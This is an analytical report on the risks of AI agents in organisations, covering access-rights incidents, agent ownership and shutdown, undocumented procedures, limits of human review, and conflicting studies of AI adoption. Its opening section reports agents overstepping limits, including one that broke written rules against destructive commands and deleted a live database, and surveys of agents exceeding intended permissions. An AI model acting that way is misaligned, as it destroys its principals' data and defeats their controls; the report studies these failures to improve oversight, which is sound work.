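Good evidence supports Amazon's position that the access was at fault. In all three incidents, narrower rights or a separate database would have prevented the loss without any change to the agent. The earlier Railway deletion suggests that the command was dangerous whoever sent it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though it published no figures.

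Those who blame the agent point out that people had held these rights without causing the same damage. Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, and knows that a live system differs from a test copy. A person who makes a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Crane adds that PocketOS was using a top model and had written rules against destructive commands, which the agent broke.

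All these parties have an interest in the answer. Amazon, which sells Kiro, blames the access settings. Crane, whose company created and stored the token, mostly blames Cursor and Railway. Railway admitted, against its own interest, that its interface needed changing, so its account of the token deserves more weight than its general remarks about agents.

Amplification means that the losses required both the agent and the excess access. They would not have happened without the agent, and better access control would have prevented them. The accidents James Reason describes also had several causes, each of them necessary.

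A single incident is weak evidence of how much an agent raises the risk. Suppose engineers and an agent each use a powerful role 100 times, and every use carries a 0.5% risk of an accident, such as a mistaken deletion. The engineers would have no accidents 61% of the time, and the agent would have at least one 39% of the time. By chance, about 24% of organisations would see accidents only from the agent, which would make it look more dangerous than the engineers. Those organisations are also the ones that make the news.

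Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They verified 344 cases of damage by agents. In 188 of these, an agent directly harmed an organisation with no attacker involved. Their categories include 65 cases of deletion and 59 of poor access control or agents getting round their limits. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total, and they do not explain the difference. They found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December.

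The researchers, who worked for a company that sells protection against such incidents, sorted the records with an AI model and reviewed the results by hand. The larger problem is that they don't know how many agents were running. Reports would rise as agents became more common, even if each agent were as safe as before.

An organisation can act without settling the matter, because it controls its own access settings but not how a model behaves. Crane concluded that written instructions to an agent are "advisory, not enforcing", and that limits must be in the systems the agent calls. An agent can't delete a database with a token that can only change web addresses, however badly it misreads its task.

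### Who answers for an agent

Access rights are easy to narrow when a system has an owner whose job it is to do so. The owner also decides who may use the system and has to get its defects fixed. An agent needs an owner too, but each person involved may assume that someone else is the owner. For example, a finance manager asks for an invoice agent, the IT department connects it, an outside company supplies the model, and a clerk lends it her login. If the agent then pays a fake invoice, the log records the payment under the clerk's name, although she did not make it.

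Before the agent starts work, the organisation should therefore settle who approved its access, who is responsible for its payments and who can switch it off at short notice. Switching it off is harder when it shares a login or a token. If the agent uses a clerk's login, cancelling that login also stops the clerk from working. If the nightly ledger job uses the agent's token, revoking the token also halts the job, so whoever is on duty may hesitate to do it.

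Giving the agent its own account, with only the rights its task needs, avoids most of these problems. The log then records which actions were the agent's, and anyone with authority can close the account without disturbing other work. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed a similar approach that adapts existing identity rules for agents.

An agent may have an owner while the system it acts on has none. Then nobody reviews the system's access list or knows what normal activity looks like. The CIO contributor describes a scenario in which a security analyst arrives on Monday to find that an agent has been writing to live systems all weekend. The log recorded every action, but no alert went off because nobody had written a rule for agents. If the system had no owner, the analyst might not check it even on Monday.

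Neglected documents can do damage in the same way. In March 2026 Amazon said that one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from "an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say who was responsible for the wiki. An engineer who had worked with the system for years might have known not to trust the page, just as the clerk knew which supplier record to use.

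The role of AI is disputed here too. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal Amazon document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them. It attributes that one incident to systems that let a user's error spread further than it should have.

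### What the surveys found

Sharma (2026) writes in *The AI risk that few organizations are governing* that most companies can count the people with access to their financial systems, but few can count the agents. Sharma, an executive at EY, which advises companies on such risks, gives no figures, but several surveys do.

ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, ran its own poll, and Compare the Cloud reported the European answers. Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents, commissioned a survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The news site Claw Times (2026) reports that survey's sample size, as well as a finding from the alliance on how companies retire agents. CIO cites another survey of security professionals without naming its sponsor.

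| Survey | Who paid | Respondents | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, worldwide | ISACA | More than 3,400 | 56% don't know how long halting an AI system would take; 12% have a documented shutdown process that they test regularly |
| ISACA, Europe, from Compare the Cloud | ISACA | 681 | 20% could not say who would be accountable for harm from AI; 21% could halt a system within half an hour |
| Cloud Security Alliance on agent security | Zenity | 445 | 53% had agents exceed their intended permissions; 47% had a security incident involving an agent in the past year |
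| Cloud Security Alliance on retiring agents, from Claw Times | Unclear | – | 21% have a formal process for retiring agents |
| Security professionals, from CIO | Not named | 1,253 | 32% of organisations lack visibility of their agents |

Some of the 56% of respondents who don't know how long a shutdown would take may work in companies where somebody else does. It is more worrying that only 12% reported a tested process, because an untested shutdown may fail when the company needs it, although some respondents may not have known that their company had tested one. It is also troubling that a fifth of European respondents could not say who would be accountable, since staff ought to know this before an incident.

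Zenity's survey needs the most caution because its sponsor benefits if agents look hard to control, and because "exceeding intended permissions" could mean anything from opening an extra file to deleting a database. According to Claw Times, only 8% of respondents said their agents had never exceeded their intended scope. That leaves 39% who didn't say either way, perhaps because many couldn't tell.

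These surveys suggest that unowned agents are common. None of them compared organisations that had strong access controls before adopting agents with organisations that had weak ones, so they can't show how much more harm unowned agents do in a badly run company than in a well-run one.

The figure on retiring agents points to a newer version of the leavers' problem. An agent that has finished its work can keep its credentials, which the alliance calls "retirement debt". When an employee leaves, payroll has to stop paying them, which gives somebody a reason to close the account. Nothing similar happens when an agent's project ends, so its access can last until someone looks for it. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend an inventory of every agent, including those that staff build with simple tools without telling the IT department.

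## How agents strain undocumented processes and human review

Some controls exist only as habits. An experienced clerk rings the warehouse before paying a certain supplier, or holds an odd invoice for a few days, which gives any problem time to surface. These habits end when an agent takes over with only the written procedure to follow. Organisations usually respond by having a person approve the agent's actions, which helps only if that person has the time and information to spot a mistake.

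### One pump, from request to payment

Suppose a factory's maintenance manager requests a pump for £4,800. The written procedure lets one manager approve purchases up to £5,000 and requires a second signature for anything above that. The purchasing department orders the pump from a supplier on the approved list, the warehouse books in the delivery, and accounts pays the invoice if it passes the three-way match.

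The staff do more than this. The purchasing clerk knows that this supplier always bills installation separately, at about £600, so she treats the purchase as £5,400 and gets the second signature. The pump arrives without its seals. The warehouse software can't record a missing part, so the worker books in a complete delivery and rings accounts to have the invoice held. Accounts pays suppliers only on Fridays, so he has three days to get through.

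An agent that follows the written procedure finds nothing wrong, because the price is below £5,000, one manager has approved it, and the order, delivery record and invoice match. It pays within minutes. The installation charge goes through later as a separate small purchase. The firm has spent £5,400 with only one manager's approval and paid in full for a pump that can't run, but its records show a compliant purchase.

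The incomplete procedure was a latent defect, and staff had been catching the problems it caused. In the loss model, the agent lowers the catch rate without breaking any rule. The Friday payment run is the easiest habit to lose because nobody thought of it as a control. The firm could make the agent wait until Friday too, but only if somebody realised the delay was useful.

Researchers documented the gap between written procedures and actual work long before AI agents. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, cite Orr's study of copier technicians, who diagnosed faults partly by swapping stories about cases that the official documents left out. They also cite a hospital study in which several AI tools scored well on tests but disappointed managers, because the tools had learned from formal records that omitted much of the experts' know-how. Li and Zhao argue from such studies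 that undocumented exceptions explain a recurring class of AI failures, but they did not count failures.

Unwritten practices can also be bad ones. The clerk who phones around for a second signature could just as easily let a friend's purchase through without one. *As Transparent as Possible, System Implementation Governance Using Process Mining* (2024) compared the logs of a newly installed system with the process its designers intended. The most common violation listed involved invoice registration and the purchase order, and occurred 576 times (6%). An agent that kept strictly to the design would end such deviations, whether they were sensible workarounds or abuses, and the counts don't show which they were.

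### Writing down the exceptions

The obvious remedy is to give the agent the missing rules, but written procedures often leave out details it needs. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) gives the example of a procedure that requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250. Such procedures rarely explain where to find the manager's ID or how to send the request. The paper concludes that an agent working from an incomplete procedure "inevitably fails", but this is too strong, because an agent can stop and ask for the missing details.

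Often the rules exist but are spread across several sources. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an invoice that doesn't match its purchase order. One document allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. A separate policy sends every difference involving medical equipment to compliance, whatever the amount. According to a third source, one subsidiary assigns these cases by plant rather than by product. An agent that finds only the first document will accept a €200 difference on a hospital ventilator from a preferred supplier and have a written rule to justify it.

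Kirchdorfer and colleagues at the software company SAP propose a shared store in which each entry contains one rule, the conditions under which it applies, its purpose and its source. If the limit falls to €100, somebody changes one entry and every agent follows it. They demonstrated this only in a proof of concept. A wrong rule also reaches every agent at once, so each entry needs an owner.

Staff may not want to supply the rules, because a full list of exceptions also shows when people departed from the procedure. Li and Zhao warn that records attributing failures to individuals can make people less candid. Some exceptions are also not worth preserving, as Birmingham found when it customised Oracle to fit its old processes.

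### Segregation of duties across a chain of agents

Suppose the factory now has four purchasing agents, each with its own account. One raises orders, one approves those within the limit, one books in deliveries and one pays. An access review finds no conflict, because no account can do two of these jobs. But a fifth agent tells the other four what to do. If it mistakes a fake quotation for a genuine request, they may carry the mistake through to payment.

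*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech, warns that a coordinating agent can hold all the duties that are meant to be segregated unless the system is designed to prevent it. It adds that a review of user accounts may not reveal this.

The chain can also fail without a coordinator. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each passes the check on single purchases, but no check adds them up, so the agent exceeds its daily limit by $20.

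In another of their examples, an insurer must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account passes. A later document adds $75,000 after the check has run, and the insurer automatically issues a quote to a customer with $285,000 of losses. The insurer needs to run the check again on the final total. A more accurate check would not help, because the first result was correct for $210,000.

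Kurady and colleagues invented these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases don't measure how often such failures happen. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives a formal model showing that the same problem is possible, but not that it is common. The nearest thing to a real case is the sales commission problem that Acciarri and Sullivan describe, which went unnoticed for nine months until somebody compared margins by hand.

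People also split purchases, which is why banks have rules against breaking up a large transaction to avoid a limit. But a clerk making her third purchase of the day probably remembers the first two, while an agent that starts each task afresh does not. The existing weakness is that no software enforces the written daily limit. Software that kept a running total would block the third purchase for the clerk and the agent alike. As with excess access, the agent causes an additional loss only in the firm with the weaker control.

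Separating agents' powers helps only if it covers more than their accounts. Uniqus Consultech recommends that an agent processing invoices should have no right to change supplier records, and that payment should require an authorisation the agent can't supply or alter. COSO adds that whoever can change an AI system's settings should not also approve its output. An agent that prepares a reconciliation and then drafts its review is checking its own work, even if a manager signs the result.

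### Review as a queue

Most organisations rely on people to catch what these checks miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation. That makes the reviewers' time a limit on how much the agents can safely do. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as a condition:

items to review × time needed per item ≤ reviewers' available time

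Suppose a reviewer has five hours a day to check invoices and a proper check takes six minutes, so she can check 50 a day. The table shows what happens as an agent sends her more. The waits come from a standard queueing formula, assuming that invoices arrive at random and every check takes the same time.

| Invoices a day | Minutes needed | If every check takes six minutes | If nothing may wait until tomorrow |
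|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 240 | Average wait of 12 minutes | Six minutes per check |
| 48 | 288 | Average wait of 72 minutes | Six minutes per check |
| 60 | 360 | Backlog grows by 10 a day | Five minutes per check |
| 150 | 900 | Backlog grows by 100 a day | Two minutes per check |

Going from 40 invoices a day to 48 adds 20% to the work but makes the wait six times as long. At 60 a day, the backlog after 20 working days is 200 invoices, or four days' work. A manager who sees suppliers waiting will probably ask her to speed up, and the firm ends up in the situation shown in the last column without anyone deciding to weaken the control.

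Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use this kind of formula to show that AI can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue. In their example, a task takes a person about an hour. With AI, checking the draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain errors that escape the check and come back as longer repairs. The average falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. If one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. Above roughly three tasks every four hours, the wait is shorter with AI.

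They also work out which drafts a sensible reviewer would skip. It pays to check a draft only if its chance of containing an error exceeds this level:

cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (skill at finding errors × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is longer, each minute a reviewer spends on one draft delays more of the others. In one simulation, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the cut-off for reading a draft rises from about an 11% chance of error to 33%. A reviewer who follows the rule would then leave a draft with a 30% chance of error unread, without being lazy or too trusting. This is a mathematical model, and the paper includes no test on real reviewers.

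Evidence from human work suggests that reviews are weaker when reviewers have less time. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they have for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Patent applications are much longer than invoices, so the size of the effect may be different for invoice review.

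It is harder to say how much agents add to reviewers' workload. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 tasks. The agents were 88% to 97% faster than people, but workers who used AI to automate their tasks took 17.7% longer, largely because they had to check and debug the output. Newer agents probably need less correction.

A model's accuracy does not reliably predict how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 1,000 invoices at six minutes each, the difference would be almost ten hours of checking.

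### What reviewers miss

Human review is limited by more than time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%).

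The reviewers did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but it was often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise it. When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time, so a manager can't rely on reviewers to report when their own review has failed.

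People spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This is consistent with rushed checks being worse, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so it doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, compared with 57% for advanced programmers.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 defects when the previous task had failed visibly, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Only six people were in the second group, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The drop is consistent with the researchers' earlier interviews, in which one user described checking closely at first and stopping once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. A more accurate agent makes fewer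 errors, but its reviewer may be less likely to notice them.

The planted defects varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The 39% is therefore not an estimate of how many bad invoices an accounts team would catch. The study also didn't test people reviewing a colleague's work for comparison, so it can't show that an agent's errors are harder to spot than a person's.

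Other studies also found that people miss agents' errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors in records of an agent's steps. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person working with a team of agents in a laboratory detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors in three experiments. Other agents caught errors too, so these figures aren't the whole team's catch rate. The person was particularly useful for judging whether results made physical sense.

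Sometimes the material a reviewer receives leaves out the problem. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance file that passes through several summaries before an underwriter reads it. The original contains five facts that support a referral, including pending litigation, but the final summary keeps only one. The underwriter reads the summary carefully and approves the file. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that checking finished output can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the work while it is under way. That would take even more of the reviewers' time.

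Undocumented processes make these problems worse, because a reviewer needs to know what to look for. Li and Zhao point out that "human in the loop" doesn't specify what the person should do. An instruction to send "complex cases" to a person leaves the agent to decide what is complex. At the factory, a useful instruction would be to ask purchasing whether a quotation leaves out installation. A firm that never wrote down its exceptions can't write that instruction, so its catch rate probably falls more than a well-documented firm's, though none of these studies compared the two.

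*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing a firm's reviewers by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many they catch. It also suggests setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it.

### Agents that did not reach production

If checking is difficult, we would expect some organisations to limit what their agents do, and there is evidence that they do. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. They graded each company's everyday use from 0 (staff using their own tools) to 5 (agents that maintain software by themselves). Seven companies were at level 1, with assistants supplied by the company. Four were at level 2, where agents carry out limited tasks, and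 one was at level 3, where people direct several agents across stages of the work.

In four companies, experiments had gone further than everyday use. The researchers identified four obstacles:

- The information an agent needed was scattered across code, documents and departments, and there was often too much of it to process at once.
- Models performed poorly on the company's own programming languages, definitions and tools.
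- The agents' behaviour varied, and automatic tests couldn't establish that the output did what the company intended.
- Confidentiality rules kept data on the premises, which often meant using smaller and weaker models.

One safety-regulated company had built agents to assess the risks of malfunctions, but couldn't document the limits of the agents' behaviour as its rules required. Every level 2 company kept a human check, which became harder to sustain as the agents produced more. Some uses worked well. One company reported that agents reviewing code had cut the time to fix bugs from days or weeks to hours.

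The company at level 3 had one cloud platform and few old systems, which fits the idea that tidier organisations can use agents more fully. But this is one company, and people there still had to judge the output. The evidence comes from interviews rather than direct observation, and covers only software development, where tests can catch many errors. Recruitment through professional networks also favoured companies already interested in AI.

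Costa (2026) argues in *The Deployment Wall* that AI projects stall at six "seams", the boundaries a system must cross before an organisation can use it: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, changes to working practices, and cost. He thinks every seam matters more with agents because they act across these boundaries as well as giving advice. He recommends closing the seams for AI assistants first and then giving agents more autonomy.

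The reasoning is plausible, but Costa doesn't test it. He describes the paper as conceptual and its project survival rates as illustrative. His model of six successive hurdles matches a widely quoted finding that about 95% of AI pilots show no measurable effect on profit, but it is easy to choose survival rates that produce this match. If 60% of projects clear each hurdle, about 5% clear all six. He offers six propositions for other researchers to test, and none of them concerns agents. Costa also works for HCLTech, a company that helps clients deploy AI.

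His main example is an unnamed global bank that built an assistant for regulatory compliance in a weekend. The bank then spent nine months and about $2m trying to connect it to its access rules and scattered old data before giving up. The assistant never went live, so it couldn't act on bad data or misuse anyone's access.

The same is true of the experiments that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues describe. Poor records and slow review can stop an agent before it does any damage, and organisations where this happens will not appear among the adopters. A study that compares only adopters could therefore find little difference between weak and strong organisations, because many of the weakest never adopted agents.

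## What measurements of AI adoption show about strong and weak organisations

Two large studies of software teams reached conflicting conclusions about whether AI affects strong and weak organisations differently. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, concludes that AI "magnifies the strengths of high-performing organizations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones". Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses activity logs from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and reports that organisations with strong engineering practices saw the same fall in quality as other organisations.

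DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. Faros AI sells software that measures engineering work. Both looked mainly at people who use AI to help write code, so their results apply only indirectly to agents that pay invoices. But both make claims about the interaction effect, which few other studies do.

### A survey of heavier and lighter users

DORA ran its survey in June and July 2025 and interviewed 78 people. It scored each respondent's AI adoption from three answers: how much they relied on AI, how often they turned to it when they had a problem to solve, and how much they trusted its output. It then compared people who had different adoption scores but were similar in other ways it considered important, such as their role.

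About 90% of respondents used AI at work, so the comparison is mostly between heavy and light users. The adoption score also includes trust, which makes high adoption look better than it is, because people whose AI tools keep breaking things will probably trust them less and score lower.

Heavier adopters of AI reported higher throughput, with changes reaching users faster and more often. They also reported more instability, with more releases that needed urgent repair or existed only to fix an earlier failure. The throughput result reverses DORA's estimate from a year earlier, when each 25% increase in AI adoption went with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability.

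The effects are small. DORA measures them in standard deviations, a unit based on how much respondents differ from one another, and its chart runs only to 0.2. With an effect of 0.1, someone who used AI more than 84% of respondents did would rank at about the 54th percentile on the outcome instead of the 50th. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the results were "not a huge improvement".

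DORA found no sign that AI adoption softened the effect of instability on burnout or product quality. It was testing the argument that instability matters less when teams can fix failures quickly with AI.

### Gains that weak organisations missed

DORA then tested whether AI's effects depended on 15 features of an organisation, and found substantial evidence for seven. The table gives the main results, using DORA's labels. "Unsubstantiated" means the survey did not establish any effect. An internal platform is the set of shared tools that developers use to build, test and release software.

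| Feature | Outcome | AI's effect where the feature is weakest | AI's effect where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good internal data | Organisation's performance | Unsubstantiated | Large increase |
| Good internal platform | Organisation's performance | Unsubstantiated | Large increase |
| AI tools connected to internal data | Code quality | Unsubstantiated | Large increase |
| Clear policy on AI | Organisation's performance | Unsubstantiated | Medium increase |
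| Frequent saving of code versions | Individual effectiveness | Medium increase | Large increase |
| Frequent use of "undo" for releases | Team performance | Unsubstantiated | Medium increase |
| Small changes | Product performance | Unsubstantiated | Medium increase |
| Small changes | Individual effectiveness | Large increase | Unsubstantiated |
| Focus on users | Team performance | Large decrease | Small increase |

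In the rows for data and platforms, weak organisations gain nothing but don't lose anything either. Heese and Pacelli's study of ERP sites found a similar pattern, with the benefits concentrated at better-prepared sites. DORA's foreword describes a similar case at Adidas, where teams that could work independently and got fast feedback became 20% to 30% more productive with AI, while teams slowed down by their ties to the company's ERP systems saw little or no benefit.

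AI amplifies a weakness only if teams with that weakness do worse when they use AI, and only the row on users shows such a loss. Neglecting users is a serious problem, but it isn't a control weakness. DORA's claim that AI magnifies dysfunctions therefore goes further than its own estimates.

DORA reports no interaction for instability, the survey outcome closest to the losses in the invoice example, so the survey gives no evidence that good data, platforms or testing habits limit the extra failures that come with AI. Relying on "undo" did not directly reduce instability. Good platforms were associated with slightly more of it, which DORA thinks is because teams take more risks when mistakes are easy to reverse.

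The measure of data quality is also based on impressions rather than an error rate. It combines views on how good the internal data are, how easy they are to reach, and how far departments keep them separate. A company with one tidy, accessible database full of wrong bank details could score well.

Chance could explain some of the interactions. Fifteen features and ten outcomes allow 150 combinations, so if one in 20 looked real by accident, there would be seven or eight false findings. DORA reported 15, and its method pulls weak estimates towards zero, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. A bigger problem is that DORA observed each organisation only once, after nearly everyone had adopted AI. Its data therefore can't show how strong each organisation was beforehand, a limitation shared by Morris's comparison of ERP adopters.

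### Before and after in the activity logs

Faros AI tracked teams for about two years using data from their work systems, such as task lists, code repositories and incident records. For each team, it compared the two quarters when the fewest developers used AI with the two quarters when the most did. The table shows the average changes.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +33.7% |
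| Code changes merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a change | +51.3% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Changes merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per change | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per change | +242.7% |

The bug figures fit the loss model fairly well. Developers merged 16% more changes, with 29% more bugs per change, so each developer produced about 50% more bugs. Roughly a third of that rise comes from the extra changes and the rest from more bugs getting through per change.

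But the changes were also 51% larger. If each contained 29% more bugs, the number of bugs per line of changed code fell by about 15%. This calculation is rough because the averages may cover different teams, but it suggests that AI-assisted code may not be worse line by line. The larger changes are harder to check, however. Faros AI says it will examine the effect of size in a future edition.

The incident figures appear inconsistent. If developers merged 16% more changes and each was 3.4 times as likely to cause an incident, monthly incidents would roughly quadruple, but they rose by only 58%. One possible reason is that Faros AI used different sets of teams for the two figures, since it needed data from only six companies to report a measure. Another is that a small increase from a low starting point can be a very large percentage, as when a team goes from one incident to four. The claim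 that incidents per change more than tripled, one of the headline results, therefore calls for more caution than the claim about bugs.

The rise in unreviewed changes is what we would expect if reviewers' queues had become too long to manage, but the text doesn't give their original share of all changes. If 10 in every 100 changes had gone unreviewed, a 31% rise in their number would mean about 13 unreviewed changes out of 116, raising the share only to 11.3%.

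Faros AI had no comparison group of teams whose AI use stayed low. A team's lowest-use quarters usually come first, so the effects of anything else that changed over the two years are counted as effects of AI. If bugs per developer would have risen by 20% anyway, the rise attributable to AI is 28%, not 54%. The company also published only measures with a statistically significant link to AI use, so readers don't see the ones that stayed the same.

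The results also changed a lot between editions. In 2025, Faros AI studied about 10,000 developers and found a 9% rise in bugs per developer and a 98% rise in merged changes. It describes the two editions as separate snapshots of different companies, but still treats the rise in bugs as an acceleration. The increase in merged changes shrank to 16% in the later edition, so the mix of companies may explain the differences as much as any trend does.

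### What supports the claim about mature organisations

Faros AI states that the decline in quality appears "regardless of baseline engineering maturity". It describes mature organisations as those with strong engineering performance before AI, disciplined delivery and high scores on DORA's measures. But it doesn't report the threshold it used to separate strong from weak organisations, how many companies were in each group, or how much bugs and incidents rose in each, all of which are needed to test for an interaction.

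The missing numbers matter more because Faros AI adjusted every measure within each company to remove differences between companies. This is a sensible way to follow a team over time, but it removes the difference in starting levels between a company with few incidents and one with many. Faros AI could still have compared how much each company changed, and may have done so, but the text includes no results from such a comparison.

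Finding no difference also doesn't show that there is none. Suppose bugs rose by an average of 30% in ten strong companies and 75% in ten weak ones, and that companies within each group varied with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. A standard significance test would miss this difference about two times in three. The study includes thousands of developers, but the evidence for a claim about organisations depends on the number of organisations, which could be small.

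Both publishers have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Faros AI, whose business is data from work systems, ends its criticism of DORA by recommending such data over surveys. Google Cloud, which publishes DORA, sells AI tools and the kind of platform that DORA says helps organisations benefit from AI. DORA has at least published its method and the direction and rough size of each interaction, whereas readers can't check Faros AI's finding on maturity.

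Some independent evidence supports the idea that strong engineering doesn't prevent strain. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI, which prompted a review of its quality and reliability controls. Spotify then changed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. A weaker organisation might not have noticed the strain or been able to respond, though one company's experience can't show this.

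### How both could be right

Faros AI blames the disagreement on surveys, which record how developers feel, and there is some evidence for this. DORA itself cites a study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, in which developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them 20% more efficient.

Perceptions of AI can also change quickly. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers an Atlassian survey in which the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. But DX, a company that measures developers' work, reports in *AI in engineering* (2026) that developers are saving more time every quarter.

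But the people DORA surveyed did notice harm, since heavy users of AI reported more instability. On average, the survey and the logs both show that teams produce more, and that more of what they produce goes wrong. The two sources differ on whether strong practices change that effect. Even this disagreement is only partial, because DORA's interactions mostly concern the benefits of AI, while the claim by Faros AI concerns the damage.

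The same numbers can produce both findings. Suppose two teams each finish 100 tasks a quarter, the strong team with 10 bugs and the weak team with 30. AI raises tasks by 34% and bugs by 54% in both teams, close to the averages in the logs. This adds 5.4 bugs for the strong team and 16.2 for the weak team. If fixing a bug takes as long as completing two tasks, the extra bugs reduce the gain of 34 tasks to about 23 for the strong team and fewer than 2 for the weak team.

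Logs would show the same proportional fall in quality in both teams, while a survey would show that AI helped the strong team and did almost nothing for the weak one. As with the two invoice firms, errors grow by the same factor in both teams, but the weak team gains more of them. Reducing the weak team's bugs first would therefore be worthwhile even if Faros AI is right that strong practices give no protection.

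The example shows only that the findings are compatible, and the teams in either study may have behaved differently. Checking this would require Faros AI to publish the change in bugs and incidents separately for strong and weak companies, in absolute numbers as well as percentages.

Timing may also matter, because DORA (2026), a guide to estimating the return on AI, predicts a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability for most organisations. The quarters of highest AI use could fall within that period. Research on ERP suggested a similar sequence, in which controls were weaker during the rollout and better years later. If strong organisations recover sooner, a comparison of early quarters would miss their advantage.

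### Growth at the top

A third set of data seems to support DORA. CircleCI, which sells a service that automatically builds and tests code, analysed more than 28 million runs of it from September 2025 in *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026). Daily runs grew by 97% over the year among the top 5% of teams, by 4% for the median team, and not at all in the bottom quarter. CircleCI concludes that AI is amplifying existing strengths.

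The pattern is weaker for the main branch, the shared version of the code from which teams release software. Main-branch runs rose by 26% for the top 5% of teams and by 1% for the top 10%, but fell by 7% for the median team. Only 70.8% of these runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. CircleCI (2026) later reported that the top 5% of teams had about nine times the median team's activity on the main branch, up from eight times in the previous report.

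These figures can't settle the question because CircleCI didn't measure which teams used AI, or how much. It also ranked teams by their activity in each year, so the top 5% in 2025 may not be the same teams as the top 5% in 2024. If 100 teams all ran ten builds a day, and the next year ten of them happened to double their activity while the rest stayed the same, the top 5% would appear to have grown by 100% and the median team not at all, even though all the teams started out equal.

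In *More code, less delivery*, a blog post about the figures, Bowley adds that a run is not the same as a delivery. The average run in the top 5% lasted six seconds, which is hardly enough time to test anything, and one team did about 136,000 runs a day. Bowley finds the evidence of a bottleneck in merging code credible but is not convinced that one team in 20 has solved it.

### From assistants to agents

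Most of this evidence predates the widespread use of agents. In DORA's survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, which DORA defined as AI working in the background with little supervision. In Faros AI's logs, agents opened fewer than 1% of code changes. This understates how much agents did, because Faros AI counts only changes that an agent wrote and submitted without a person starting the process. Faros AI attributes much of the growth in accepted AI code, from 20% to 60%, to tools in which an agent edits the files directly and a person decides to submit the result.

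Faros AI predicts that removing the person would put far more pressure on every measure, but it has no data on this. The damage would probably depend on what replaced the person's checks.

AI agents' errors could cause larger losses in business records than in software. Developers keep every earlier version of their code, test changes automatically and can often reverse a bad release in minutes. A finance department can correct a ledger entry, but it may never recover money sent to the wrong account. If software teams let more errors through when their output rises, there is little reason to expect a department with fewer automatic checks to let fewer through.

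Newer data from DORA would have helped. In December 2025 DORA (2025) was still telling readers to wait for the next survey. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that in September 2026 DORA announced it would run no survey that year and publish no 2026 edition. Circei, who runs a company that sells engineering measurements, says DORA wants to move faster than an annual survey allows and to rely more on interviews and observation.

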